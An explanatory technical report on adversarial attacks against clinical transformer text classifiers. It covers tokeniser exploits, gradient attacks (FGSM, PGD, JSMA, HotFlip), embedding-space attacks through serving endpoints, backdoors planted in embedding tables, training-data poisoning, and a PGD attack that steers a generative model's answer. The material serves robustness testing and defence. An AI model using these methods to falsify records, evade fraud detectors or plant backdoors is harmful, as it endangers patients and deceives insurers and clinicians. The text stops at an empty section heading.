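# Attacks on the Token Embeddings of Clinical Transformer Classifiers, and How to Defend Against Them

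## How a clinical classifier reads a record, and where an attacker can interfere

A clinical text classifier is a machine-learning model that takes part of a patient's record and returns a label. Developers build these models to assign diagnosis codes to a discharge summary, flag notes that mention an adverse drug event, or estimate the risk that a patient will die in hospital. Many are transformers, neural networks that turn each piece of the text into a list of numbers and then, layer by layer, update each list using the others.

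A clinical classifier can do well on ordinary records and still fail on an adversarial example, a record that someone has altered to fool it. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) traces the first formal description of such inputs to 2004, when researchers studied how spammers got past filters by adding innocent text or replacing telltale words with synonyms. An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model to cause a wrong prediction, while a poisoning attack changes the data from which the model learns. In a transformer, both work through the numbers that represent each piece of text.

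### From a sentence to a label

Finlayson and colleagues made up this line for a hypothetical model that scores the risk of opioid abuse: "The patient has a history of back pain and chronic alcohol abuse." Before the model can do any arithmetic, a program called a tokeniser cuts the line into tokens, the units the model reads. A token in text is a word or a piece of a word, but in other clinical models it can be a billing code or a patch of an image.

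BERT, the 2018 Google model that is the basis for many clinical text models, uses a tokeniser called WordPiece, which has a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "patient" has its own entry. If a word has no entry, WordPiece splits off the longest prefix that is in the vocabulary, then repeats this on the rest of the word until nothing is left.

A misspelling can change how this procedure splits a word. Suppose the vocabulary contains "place" and the word-ending "bo", so that "placebo" becomes two tokens. Swapping two letters gives "plaecbo", which no longer begins with "place". The tokeniser falls back on shorter pieces and might, for example, return "pla", "ec" and "bo", depending on the vocabulary. A nurse reads past the typo, but the model receives a different sequence of tokens that probably never appeared in its training data.

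The misspelling comes from Moradi and Samwald (2021), *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*. The model had to name the relation between treatment and disease in a sentence about a child who received a capsule containing either placebo or methylphenidate. When the sentence contained "testting", "recieved", "capsul" and "plaecbo", the answer changed from "treatment only" to "none". All four typos were introduced together, so "plaecbo" alone may not have been enough. Across their experiments, altering characters did more damage than altering words. Moradi and Samwald suggest that the models had rarely seen the resulting word pieces in training and so had learned no proper representation for them. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

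Each token has an identifying number that corresponds to one row of the embedding table, a stored matrix with a row for every entry in the vocabulary. That row is the token's vector, or embedding. Hugging Face's *BERT*, the reference documentation for the most common implementation, gives default sizes of 30,522 rows and 768 numbers per row, or about 23.4 million numbers in total. The version of BERT that keeps capital letters, whose vocabulary BioBERT reuses, has about 29,000 rows, or about 22.3 million numbers, which is roughly a fifth of the model's 110 million parameters.

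The model then adds information about order. For a token t at position i, the vector that enters the first layer is, before a rescaling step,

x = E[t] + P[i] + S[s]

where E is the embedding table, P is a second table with one row for each of 512 positions, and S is a two-row table that marks which of two text passages the token belongs to. Without P, the model could not tell "pain, no fever" from "fever, no pain". The 512 rows also set a ceiling. A longer note needs cutting or splitting, and if the software keeps only the beginning, somebody who pastes a long paragraph at the top of a note pushes the end of it out of the model's sight.

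Next come 12 attention layers, each with 12 parallel units called heads. Within a head, the model computes three shorter lists of 64 numbers from every token's vector: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i places on token j is

a(i, j) = softmax over j of (q(i) · k(j) / √64)

where the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output for token i is the average of all the values under those weights. This is how the vector for "abuse" comes to carry information from "alcohol" next to it. By the last layer every vector depends on every token in the input, so a change to one row at the bottom can influence the whole result.

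To predict a label, BERT uses a special marker that the tokeniser puts at the start of every sequence. The classifier takes the marker's final vector, passes it through one more small layer, and computes a score for each label. If exactly one label applies, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In diagnosis coding, a patient usually has several codes at once, so each score goes through its own sigmoid function, and the operator sets a threshold for each code. SGLang, an open-source program for running models as a service, gives the example of two scores of 2.0, which become two independent probabilities of about 0.88. An attacker who wants to remove one code therefore has to push only that code's probability below its threshold.

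The input is discrete until the embedding lookup, where each position takes one of about 30,000 rows. After the lookup, the model does smooth arithmetic on whatever 768 numbers it receives for each position, even if they match no row. A record-edit attack changes words, characters or codes before the lookup. An embedding-space attack changes the vectors directly, so it may produce vectors that no text could. A change in the vectors is realisable if some actual text or code sequence would produce it.

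The clinical versions of BERT differ mainly in their training text. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. BioBERT continued that training on PubMed abstracts and full-text biomedical papers, and Bio-ClinicalBERT continued from BioBERT on two million notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. A developer then adds an output layer and fine-tunes the whole model, which means training it further on labelled records for the task. Two encoders from 2025, Clinical ModernBERT and BioClinical ModernBERT, build on a redesigned BERT that accepts up to 8,192 tokens and has a vocabulary of about 50,000. They handle position inside the attention layers instead of adding position vectors from a table. The token lookup is unchanged, so an attacker can interfere at the same points, but most published attacks on clinical text used the older models.

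### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each number of each token vector. A black-box attacker sees only the model's output, which is a label and perhaps a confidence score. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on the security of healthcare AI, adds a grey-box category for attackers who know the model family or the preprocessing and can build a stand-in model to practise on.

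The grey-box case deserves more attention for clinical text because anyone can download BioBERT and Bio-ClinicalBERT. An attacker who correctly guesses which one a hospital fine-tuned has a model closely related to the hospital's, including a similar embedding table. Moradi and Samwald remark that attackers in realistic scenarios usually have no access to a model's internals, which is true of the fine-tuned weights but much less true of the base model.

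### Changing the record

The opioid example shows the simplest form of interference. The note's author replaces "back pain" with "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" with "alcohol dependence", and the predicted risk drops from high to low. Finlayson and colleagues offered this as an illustration and did not run a model on it. Lumbago is a fair synonym for back pain, but ICD-10, the international classification of diagnoses, gives alcohol abuse and alcohol dependence separate codes, and dependence is generally the more serious diagnosis. The low score would still be wrong, but the second substitution changes the note's meaning.

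Their billing example is closer to what people already do. In the United States, insurers run claims through automated fraud detectors, and providers have long shaped their records with the insurer's decision in mind. A crude way to do this is upcoding, which means billing for a service related to but more expensive than the one performed. More subtly, the Endocrine Society's website advised providers not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination, and to bill instead for component diseases such as hypertension. The resulting claim omits a true code without adding a false one. Finlayson and colleagues point out that adversarial methods could automate the search for combinations that insurers will pay for. In a classifier whose tokens are codes, this is a token substitution that a spelling check would miss, because nothing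 is misspelt.

People may also manipulate a classifier for reasons other than greed. If an insurer uses a risk score to refuse opioid prescriptions, a physician who is certain that her patient needs the drug might type whatever phrases get the request approved. In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Slee (2019) objected to treating such behaviour as a threat at all, arguing that adversarial examples look a lot like the workarounds people use to fix a system's mistakes, and that the proposed remedies may do more harm than good. This objection matters for testing because an attack usually counts as successful only if it turns a correct prediction wrong. If the physician is right about her patient, her edit moves the prediction towards the truth and so doesn't count, though it still shows the insurer that a few words can steer its model. To distinguish such a correction from a successful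 attack, a tester needs the patient's true label and can't use the model's original prediction in its place.

Other people also have reasons to manipulate clinical data. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a trial sponsor who alters post-treatment data so that an algorithm measures the desired improvement. Chang and colleagues describe patients who distort what they report to get sick leave or avoid a stigmatized diagnosis, and practitioners who want a prediction that justifies unnecessary tests. As evidence of such practitioners, they cite a US prosecution of 193 defendants, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over fraud that caused $1.6 billion in losses. None of those cases required an attack on a classifier, and in 2019 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. But the history of billing fraud shows that people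 with write access to patient records sometimes falsify them for money.

Write access is also nearly all this attack needs. Seeing the output helps, because the attacker can try one wording after another. Finlayson and colleagues propose storing a digital fingerprint of the data when it is captured, so that an investigator can later detect tampering. This would catch a change made between the hospital system and the classifier, but not a note that its own author worded to mislead.

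### Changing the vectors on their way into the model

After the lookup, token vectors are numbers in memory, and an attacker who can alter them there does not need to replace words in the record with synonyms. Hugging Face documents an optional input, `inputs_embeds`, that lets the caller supply vectors directly and skip the embedding table. A tester with a copy of the weights can therefore run an embedding-space attack in a few lines of code. Whether an outsider can do the same to a running service depends on which inputs the service accepts.

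Attackers usually cannot submit their own embedding vectors to a dedicated classifier. For vLLM, another widely used serving program, the manual page *Classification Usages* lists text and token numbers as the permitted contents of the endpoint's input field. SGLang has the same restriction on its classification endpoint, which supports BERT classifiers. Token numbers give an attacker slightly more freedom than text, since they allow sequences that the tokeniser would never produce, but every vector still comes from the embedding table.

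SGLang's text generation endpoint, by contrast, accepts ready-made vectors as well as text and token numbers. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* describes an equivalent feature that stays off until the operator sets a flag, and advises setting it only for trusted users. It warns that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the engine, but does not discuss misclassification. Some teams classify notes by asking a generative model for a label, and doing so on a server with the flag on opens the direct route to an attacker. vLLM also allows vectors inside chat messages for generation. Its classification endpoint takes chat messages too, so an operator who uses that format should check whether vectors get through.

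An operator may turn the feature on to protect privacy. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, from the manual for its Dynamo serving software, promotes vectors for this purpose because the sensitive text never reaches the inference server. In a related NVIDIA design, a proxy in front of the model turns prompts into vectors and forwards them. The vectors then travel between machines, and an intruder on that path could alter them without changing the text in the record, so a reviewer who later compared the note with the prediction would find no trace of an edit.

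An embedding-space attack on an ordinary hosted classifier requires an insider, an intruder, or an unusual configuration. Such attacks are mainly useful for testing. They give a tester a demanding measure of the model's sensitivity, and the gradients used to compute them guide the search for edits that an attacker could make in real text.

According to vLLM's *Security*, setting an API key on a vLLM server does not protect the `/classify` endpoint. Anyone who can reach the server over the network can still query the classifier without credentials, which is the access a black-box attacker needs for a record-edit attack. The developers recommend placing the server behind a reverse proxy, a separate server that forwards only approved kinds of request and can limit their rate.

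### Changing the stored table or the training data

The embedding table is stored in the same file as the other weights. An attacker who can write to that file can change one token's row, which is 768 numbers out of 110 million, or about 0.0007 per cent of the model. The classifier then processes every record containing that token differently and gives the same output as before for all other records. This makes the table a convenient place for a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. A test on ordinary records will miss the backdoor unless one of them contains the trigger.

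An attacker can gain write access through the server as well as the disk. On vLLM servers that generate text, the API key also does not cover the endpoint for updating weights, as vLLM acknowledges. SGLang, by contrast, refuses requests to reload weights from disk unless the operator has set a separate administrator key. Publishing a pretrained clinical model is an easier route, since the publisher controls its embedding table before any hospital downloads it. Chang and colleagues single out researchers who build base models as perhaps the best placed to compromise a model's integrity.

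Poisoning the training data requires no access to the finished model. The attacker adds or alters some of the training records and may also control their labels. The "clean-label" variant, in which the attacker does not control the labels, is harder. Fine-tuning on the poisoned records then corrupts the model's weights. The 2026 analysis *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* cites studies that planted backdoors in language models of up to 13 billion parameters through several kinds of fine-tuning. It also treats federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records, as a known weak point, because one malicious participant can send poisoned updates. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) names pharmaceutical companies and healthcare providers as potential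 attackers. That study manipulated models into recommending ibuprofen for patients with renal disease, but the models were generative, so its results apply to classifiers only by analogy.

### What practitioners find realistic

Threat models usually come from security researchers, who seldom work on wards. Chang and colleagues asked 106 US healthcare practitioners, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, how realistic common threat models were. About a quarter of the sample were nurses, while pharmacists, administrators, therapists and physicians each made up between 12 and 15 per cent. About 40 per cent of the sample had more than ten years' experience.

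The respondents found several scenarios plausible: cloud providers who improperly access patient data, outside healthcare organisations that manipulate predictions, rival companies that target a system, and criminals who disrupt one with malware. Only the manipulation of predictions is clearly the kind of attack this report covers, since the others mostly concern privacy and disruption.

The respondents also rated how feasible it would be for each type of adversary to obtain each capability, with higher scores meaning more feasible. For altering a model's input data, cybercriminals scored 5.18, practitioners 4.58, cloud providers 4.53 and patients 2.40. They rated direct access to a model's parameters or architecture less feasible for nearly every group, with cybercriminals at 4.94, practitioners at 3.25 and patients at 1.96, though cloud providers rose slightly to 4.69. The highest score,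 5.65, was for practitioners obtaining a system's recommendations. The respondents therefore see their own colleagues as able to edit a model's input and see its output but not to access its internals, which fairly describes a black-box attacker who edits records.

These scores reflect perceptions, and the sample included only one healthcare IT administrator, so the figures for access to parameters are close to guesswork. The low score for patients may also be misleading. Patients cannot break into a hospital database, but their account of symptoms goes into the note, and in telemedicine it may be entered verbatim. Chang and colleagues themselves describe patient-supplied data as open to manipulation.

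Survey respondents' most common worry about AI incidents was inaccuracy caused by poor data quality. This problem needs no attacker, which makes it a useful baseline for judging attacks. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) tested GPT, Llama and BlueBERT, a biomedical BERT, on health-related text with random typos, sound-alike words and deletions. Performance improved or fell by less than 5 per cent in 151 of 270 conditions. For BlueBERT on medical abstracts, 28 of 36 conditions were stable, even though the heaviest setting put typos in half the characters. Good results on random noise are weak evidence of robustness to attacks, because noise mostly hits unimportant words while an attacker picks the ones that matter. A tester who runs both can see how much of the damage comes from the choice of edit.

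The table shows which attackers to include. For each one, it gives Chang and colleagues' rating for the capability the attacker would need most.

| Attacker | What they change | Access to assume | Feasibility rating | Include when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician or billing staff | Words and codes in the record | Black-box, with repeated queries | 4.58 (altering input) | A payment, approval or audit depends on the output |
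| Patient | Self-reported text | Black-box, few or no queries | 2.40 (altering input) | Patients' own words reach the model |
| Intruder or cloud insider | Vectors in transit, stored table | White-box | 4.94 and 4.69 (access to the model) | Vectors cross a network, or outsiders host the weights |
| Supplier of a base model or dataset | Stored table, training data | Control before delivery | 3.75 (access to the model) and 4.10 (training data), for researchers | Weights or training records come from outside |
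| Nobody: ordinary errors | Typos and omissions | None | Not rated | Always, as the baseline |

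## Attacks computed on the token vectors

Unlike random typos, an attack aims for the change that does the most damage, and a tester who has the model's weights can compute such a change directly on the token vectors. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem in a form that covers most of the methods below:

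maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ in A

Here x is the sequence of token vectors, y is the record's true label, and δ is the attacker's change to the vectors. The loss L rises as the model gives less probability to the true label. The set A contains the changes the attacker may make. For a note of n tokens in a standard BERT, x and δ each contain n × 768 numbers. The attack raises the loss that training lowers, by adjusting the input and leaving the weights fixed.

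The choice of A determines what a successful attack means. Mądry and colleagues worked with images and let each pixel change by at most a small amount ε, because a viewer would hardly notice. That reasoning doesn't apply to token vectors, because a clinician reads the words and never sees the vectors. We therefore can't infer from a small ε what she would notice.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

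The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It changes the input once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The tester runs the record through the model and computes the loss for the true label. She backpropagates to get the gradient ∇L of that loss with respect to every input number. FGSM keeps only the gradient's signs and moves each number by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

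Suppose a note has a single token with the vector (0.4, −0.2). The classifier multiplies these numbers by the weights (1.0, −0.5) and adds the results, which gives a score of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. A score above 0 means "high risk", which is the correct label for this patient, so the attacker wants to lower the score. Decreasing the first number and increasing the second both lower it, so the step has signs −1 and +1. With a step size of 0.4, the vector becomes (0.0, 0.2), the score drops to −0.1, and the label changes to "low risk".

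Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, for a linear classifier like this one, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the limit. Changing each number lowers the score by ε times the size of its weight, so the total drop is 0.4 × (1.0 + 0.5) = 0.6. With N input numbers and weights of average size m, the drop is ε × m × N, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to fail in the same way.

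### Several small steps: projected gradient descent

A transformer is not linear, so the best direction can change as the vectors move. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed for speed and not for finding the smallest damaging change, and notes that an iterative version does better. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a smaller step of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

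x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) )

The projection Π returns the result to the allowed set. If no number may move by more than ε, Π clips any number that has gone too far. In the example, steps of 0.1 lower the score from 0.5 to 0.35, 0.2, 0.05 and −0.1. A fifth step would leave the allowed region, so Π returns the vector to (0.0, 0.2). PGD ends at the same point as FGSM because the gradient of a linear model never changes direction.

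PGD needs enough steps to reach the edge of the region being tested and for the loss to level off. Five steps of 0.001 from the original vectors can move a number by at most 0.005, so a tester who set ε to 0.01 would explore only part of the region she claims to have tested. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from random points around the same image and found that the loss leveled off after a few steps. When they repeated this from 100,000 starting points for a few images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that attacks relying only on gradients would rarely find a much higher loss than PGD does. Their networks classified small images, so a tester of a clinical BERT should check that the loss levels off there too and try several starting points.

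Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, compared FGSM with iterative attacks on medical images. With full access to the model, FGSM succeeded in 91.5 per cent of cases on average, and the iterative attacks, which took ten steps, in at least 97.7 per cent. When they computed the attack on one model and used it against another, FGSM and the individual iterative attacks all succeeded in between 80.5 and 81.4 per cent of cases, so the extra steps made almost no difference. The networks had been trained on ordinary photographs and not fine-tuned on the medical images. The comparison between attacks is still of some use, but the success rates are a poor guide to how a working diagnostic model would perform under attack.

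PGD also works on the token vectors of a generative language model. Miljković, Gnjatović and colleagues (2026), in *An Embedding-Space Adversarial Attack against the Qwen Large Language Model*, gave a small model three maths scores and asked who had the best result. It correctly named Marko, who had 91. They then used PGD to adjust the token vectors towards a chosen answer without changing the text, and the model named Milan, who had 88. This attack subtracts the gradient step because it lowers the loss for the attacker's answer instead of raising the loss for the true one. They showed only one example and gave no value for ε, so the result shows that the attack is possible but not how small a change is enough.

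### What a bound means for a sequence of vectors

A max-norm (L∞) bound limits the change to each individual number to at most ε. The attacker can still change every token at once, and longer notes give her more numbers to change. In BERT, a 20-token sentence has 15,360 numbers and a full 512-token input has 393,216. With ε = 0.001, the total change can have a straight-line length of up to 0.12 in the sentence and 0.63 in the full input. Success rates at the same ε are therefore not comparable between short and long records.

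A tester can instead limit the straight-line length of the change (the L2 norm). With one limit for the whole sequence, the attacker may put all of the change into one token, which a separate limit for each token prevents. A third option is to limit how many tokens change, regardless of how far they move (L0). This is closest to a real edit, which replaces a few words and leaves the rest unchanged. Max-norm PGD does nearly the opposite, moving every token a short distance.

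Even a precise ε is ambiguous unless the tester states where the change is added and which positions it covers. BERT rescales the vectors after adding the position information, so a change of 0.01 before rescaling is a different attack from a change of 0.01 after it. The classifier bases its prediction on the special marker at the start of the sequence, which the author of a note cannot edit. An attack that shifts the marker's vector may be a fair model of an intruder on the server, but not of a dishonest clinician writing a note.

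### A few large changes: the Jacobian saliency method

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes few input numbers and changes each by a lot. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, built it on the Jacobian, a table that records how strongly each output F(j) responds to each input number x(i). To push the model towards a target class t, the attacker computes for every input number

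saliency(i) = ∂F(t)/∂x(i) × | Σ ∂F(j)/∂x(i) |

where the sum runs over all classes other than t. The saliency is zero if raising x(i) would lower the target's output or raise the combined output of the others. The attacker raises the number with the highest saliency by a fixed amount, recomputes the Jacobian, and repeats until the model predicts t or she has used up her allowance of changes. A mirror-image formula finds numbers to lower.

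In the example, suppose the score is the output for "high risk" and its negative is the output for "low risk". Lowering the first number has a saliency of 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0, while raising the second has a saliency of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. JSMA therefore changes the first number. Lowering it by 0.6 gives (−0.2, −0.2), with a score of −0.1. FGSM reached the same score by moving both numbers by 0.4.

Papernot and colleagues made a classifier read a handwritten digit as any other digit of their choice 97.1 per cent of the time, while altering an average of 4.02 per cent of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. They changed pixels in pairs because few single pixels met both conditions in the formula. An image is still an image after one pixel changes, but changing one of the 768 numbers in a token vector produces a vector that almost certainly belongs to no token. A version of JSMA for text therefore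 has to choose among whole tokens.

### When no token has the right vector

The same problem affects FGSM and PGD. In the example, (0.0, 0.2) flips the label, but an attacker who can only edit the record needs a token with that vector. Suppose the vocabulary contains two other tokens, at (0.3, 0.1) and (−0.5, 0.6). The first is nearest to the FGSM result, at a distance of 0.32, but its score is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, so the label stays at high risk. The second scores −0.8 and flips the label, but it lies 1.20 from the original token, almost four times as far as the first. Distance in the embedding table is only a rough guide to meaning, but a token that far away probably means something different, and a reader may notice the change.

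The first token is inside the region the attacker was allowed to search, since neither of its numbers differs from the original's by more than 0.3. It is the only substitute token in the region, and it does not fool the model, although another vector there does. A test on vectors can overstate the danger from text because it counts this record as a successful attack, while a test of real tokens in the same region would count it as a failure.

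An attack on the token vectors can also understate a record's vulnerability. With ε = 0.3, the best point the attacker can reach is (0.1, 0.1), which scores 0.05 and does not change the label. A tester who relied on this result would call the record safe, although substituting the distant token still changes the label.

Real embedding tables have wide gaps between token vectors. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured these gaps in BERT-tiny, a miniature BERT, in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, which studies whether the model's attention patterns survive small changes to the vectors. They used max-norm bounds of 0.001 to 0.002, which they put at 3 to 7 per cent of the nearest token swap. This implies that the nearest swap is a change of about 0.03. No token swap fits inside such a bound, so any attack that succeeds there is unrealisable. The spacing will differ in a clinical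 model with its own table, but a tester can measure it the same way before choosing ε.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) met this obstacle in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, when they adapted the Jacobian attack to film reviews. Their model was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, with a dictionary of 10,000 words and 128 numbers per word. For each word they changed, they worked out whether each of the 128 numbers should go up or down to change the prediction, then substituted the dictionary word whose numbers differed from the original's in the directions that best matched. They repeated this on further words until the prediction changed. The attack fooled the model on all 2,000 training reviews and changed about 9 words per review on average, where the average review had 71 words.

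The rule is obviously weak because it uses direction and ignores distance. In the two-number example, both substitute tokens have a lower first number and a higher second number than the original. Both match the attacker's desired pattern, (−, +), so the rule does not separate the harmless one from the one that flips the label. It also includes no check on grammar or meaning. In a negative review that began "I wouldn't rent this one", the attack replaced "I" with "Excellent", which any reader would notice.

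### Image patches have no such gap

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It computes each patch's vector by multiplying the pixel values p by a matrix W and adding a constant, rather than choosing from a fixed table of vectors. A change δ in the pixels therefore moves the vector by Wδ, so small changes in the pixels give small changes in the vector. The attacker can optimise the image directly, without searching for the nearest token afterwards. Image files store pixels in discrete steps, but these are very fine. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled an image classifier with a pixel change of ε = 0.007, which matched the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

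Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, used this freedom on medical images. They paired each image with one from a different diagnostic class and adjusted the first until the model's internal representation of it resembled that of the second. If f(x) is the representation of image x, their method minimises

½ ‖ f(x + δ) − f(target) ‖²

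by gradient descent, and after each step it clips every pixel to within ε of its original value. The attack follows the same pattern as PGD, but it aims at a representation near the end of the network instead of at the loss.

The main tests used MIL-VT, a vision transformer that Shams and colleagues fine-tuned on photographs of the retina. On a dataset with five grades of diabetic eye disease, its accuracy fell from 81.3 per cent to between 5 and 6 per cent. On a second dataset, which only distinguishes healthy from diseased eyes, it fell from 87.2 to about 27 per cent. The accuracy of another model, MedViT, fell by 73.3 percentage points on images of blood cells but by only 22.8 on skin lesions. Raising the perturbation bound ε from 0.02 to 0.10 made almost no difference to the results for MIL-VT.

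Shams and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible, based on visual inspection and standard measures of image similarity. On the first retinal dataset, the structural similarity between original and altered images averaged 0.972, where 1 means identical. This is good evidence that the images looked alike, although an ophthalmologist looking for tiny lesions may notice changes that barely affect a general similarity score. An attacker can save the altered pixels as an image and submit it, so these accuracy figures represent a real threat much more closely than figures from an equally unrestricted search over a note's token vectors.

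### HotFlip: estimating the best swap

For text, an attacker can keep the gradient and give up moving the vectors freely. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used it to predict which swap of one real token for another would raise the loss most. For the token at position i, with E again as the embedding table, the predicted effect of a replacement w is

ΔL ≈ (E[w] − E[token i]) · ∇L(i)

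where ∇L(i) is the part of the gradient that belongs to position i. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) writes the estimate in this form and uses it to alter text so that a rival learns less from training on it. The formula takes the step from the old vector to the new one and measures how far it goes in the damaging direction, so it accounts for distance as well as signs.

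Trying every replacement in a 100-token note with a vocabulary of 30,522 would take about three million runs of the model, whereas HotFlip needs one forward run, one backward run, and some multiplications that take little compute. To make several swaps, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search, which keeps a handful of the most promising partly altered texts, recomputes the gradient for each, and makes another swap in each.

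In the two-number example, the formula predicts that the near token will lower the score by 0.25 and the far token by 1.3. Both predictions are exact because the classifier is linear. A transformer is nonlinear, so the gradient is reliable only close to the original vector, and swapping a token moves the vector well outside that range. A careful tester therefore uses the estimate to shortlist tokens, then runs the model on them.

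Without added constraints, HotFlip picks the far token regardless of its meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues worked mostly with a news classifier that reads individual characters, and changing a few letters seldom hides a text's meaning. They fooled the classifier on more than 90 per cent of test items, even when they counted only wrong answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence.

HotFlip had to add rules for swapping whole words. The old and new words needed a cosine similarity above 0.8, which means that their vectors point in nearly the same direction, and had to be the same part of speech. Very common words were excluded. Under these rules, HotFlip fooled a film-review classifier on 41 sentences, 2 per cent of those the classifier had labelled correctly, with one or two swaps each. Neither substitute in the two-number example would pass the similarity rule, since their cosines are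 0.71 and −0.92. The 2 per cent result shows that requiring plausible replacements can greatly weaken an attack, but it comes from a small convolutional network and a strict set of rules, so it doesn't show that transformers are safe from word swaps.

HotFlip is better suited to records made of billing or diagnosis codes than to prose. Each code is a single token, so swapping one token vector for another changes exactly one code in the record. The attacker still needs a rule for which codes could plausibly replace each other.

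### Searching over token probabilities

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, found another way to search with gradients and still end up with real tokens. Their attack keeps a list of probabilities for each position, one for every token in the vocabulary. It feeds the model a weighted average of token vectors,

e(π) = Σ π(j) · E[j]

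where π(j) is the probability of token j. The averages vary smoothly, so the attacker can adjust the probabilities by gradient descent. A device called the Gumbel-softmax adds random noise before computing them, and a temperature setting controls how close each list comes to choosing a single token. The search begins with nearly all the weight on the original text.

The attack minimises a loss with three parts. The first is a margin term, which falls to zero once a wrong label outscores the true one by a set amount. The second penalises text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the third penalises text whose meaning drifts from the original, as measured with another model's vectors. After 100 rounds, the attacker samples texts from the token probabilities until the classifier mislabels one, up to a limit of 100 samples.

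The attack cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1 to 2.5 per cent on news topics and from 93.0 to 3.0 per cent on film reviews. Guo and colleagues calculated these figures after turning the tokens back into text and tokenising it again, which can change the tokens. For example, the attack might spell "juicy" with the pieces "jui" and "cy", but the tokeniser splits the word into "juic" and "y". Such mismatches affected about 2 per cent of tokens and rarely made the attack fail. The results therefore apply to text that somebody could type, which is a much stronger finding than success on free vectors.

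The attack also worked without access to the target's internals, using only the labels it returned. Guo and colleagues optimised the probabilities on GPT-2, an early generative model they had fine-tuned for the same task, then tried samples on BERT until one succeeded. On film reviews, this reduced BERT's accuracy to 8.5 per cent after an average of 116 queries. Copying the approach against a hospital's classifier would require labelled records for a similar task and a server that allows that many queries.

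It is less certain whether the altered texts keep their meaning. In one example from Guo and colleagues, the model classifies whether two statements about pesticide limits contradict each other. The attack changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", and the prediction moved away from "contradiction". The new statement arguably no longer contradicts the first, so the model may have been right to change its answer. In a clinical note, the word "no" often separates a patient who has a condition from one who doesn't, and an attack can remove it even if the average drift in meaning is small. A language model trained on encyclopaedia articles, like the one Guo and colleagues used to measure fluency for BERT, would also be poorly suited to assessing a ward note full of abbreviations.

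A mixture of tokens can also flip the label when its most probable token doesn't. In the two-number example, mixing 60 per cent of the original token with 40 per cent of the far one gives an average of (0.04, 0.12), with a score of −0.02. That flips the label, but the most probable token is still the original. In *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) therefore computed the attack's loss twice, once on the mixture and once on the most probable tokens alone. They also criticised the simpler approach of optimising a vector and then taking the nearest word, because the last step introduces a large error.

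The attack by Liu and colleagues produces misspellings, which are common in hurried clinical notes. A transformer that reads word pieces has no gradient for single letters, so they replace pieces. They use gradients to find the most influential words, cut each into at least three pieces, and search for a new middle piece that looks similar and has a similar length. For example, "Dallas" can become "da11as". They report higher success rates and fewer altered characters than earlier attacks on general text. A method like this could deliberately search for typos such as "plaecbo".

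### Gradient attacks on text classifiers since 2025

Recent attacks often use the gradient only to choose which words to replace. In *Breaking BERT*, Subedi, Shah and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT to classify the sentiment of tweets and used gradients to rank the words by their influence on the prediction. They then replaced the top words with substitutes of similar meaning until the model stopped classifying a negative tweet as negative or lost confidence. Every substitute is a real word, so the attack doesn't have to convert altered vectors back into tokens. The drawback is that the gradient doesn't guide the choice of substitute.

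*WADBERT* (2026) tests a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests against four black-box attacks, which use only the model's output, and one attack that ranks words by gradient. It reports accuracies under attack of between 63 and 84 per cent, but limited robustness to the gradient-based attack. It also warns that an altered request with a high similarity score may be invalid or no longer malicious. The same caution applies to clinical records, where a sentence can still score as similar after the diagnosis in it has changed.

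Gradients computed on one model are also harder to reuse against another for text than for images. *SEP-Attack* (2026) attributes this to the discreteness of text and differences between tokenisers. Two clinical models with different vocabularies may split the same drug name differently, so a token swap that works on one may not exist in the other. BioBERT reuses an existing BERT vocabulary, which removes this obstacle for anyone attacking a model built on it.

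Some robustness tests don't use gradients. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) applied a fixed set of surface changes to text and ran no automated search. Such a test takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it should be grouped with the random-noise baseline because it doesn't search for the model's weaknesses. An attacker can do that even without the weights, by trying one edit after another and watching the output.

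## Attacks that edit words, characters or codes in a record

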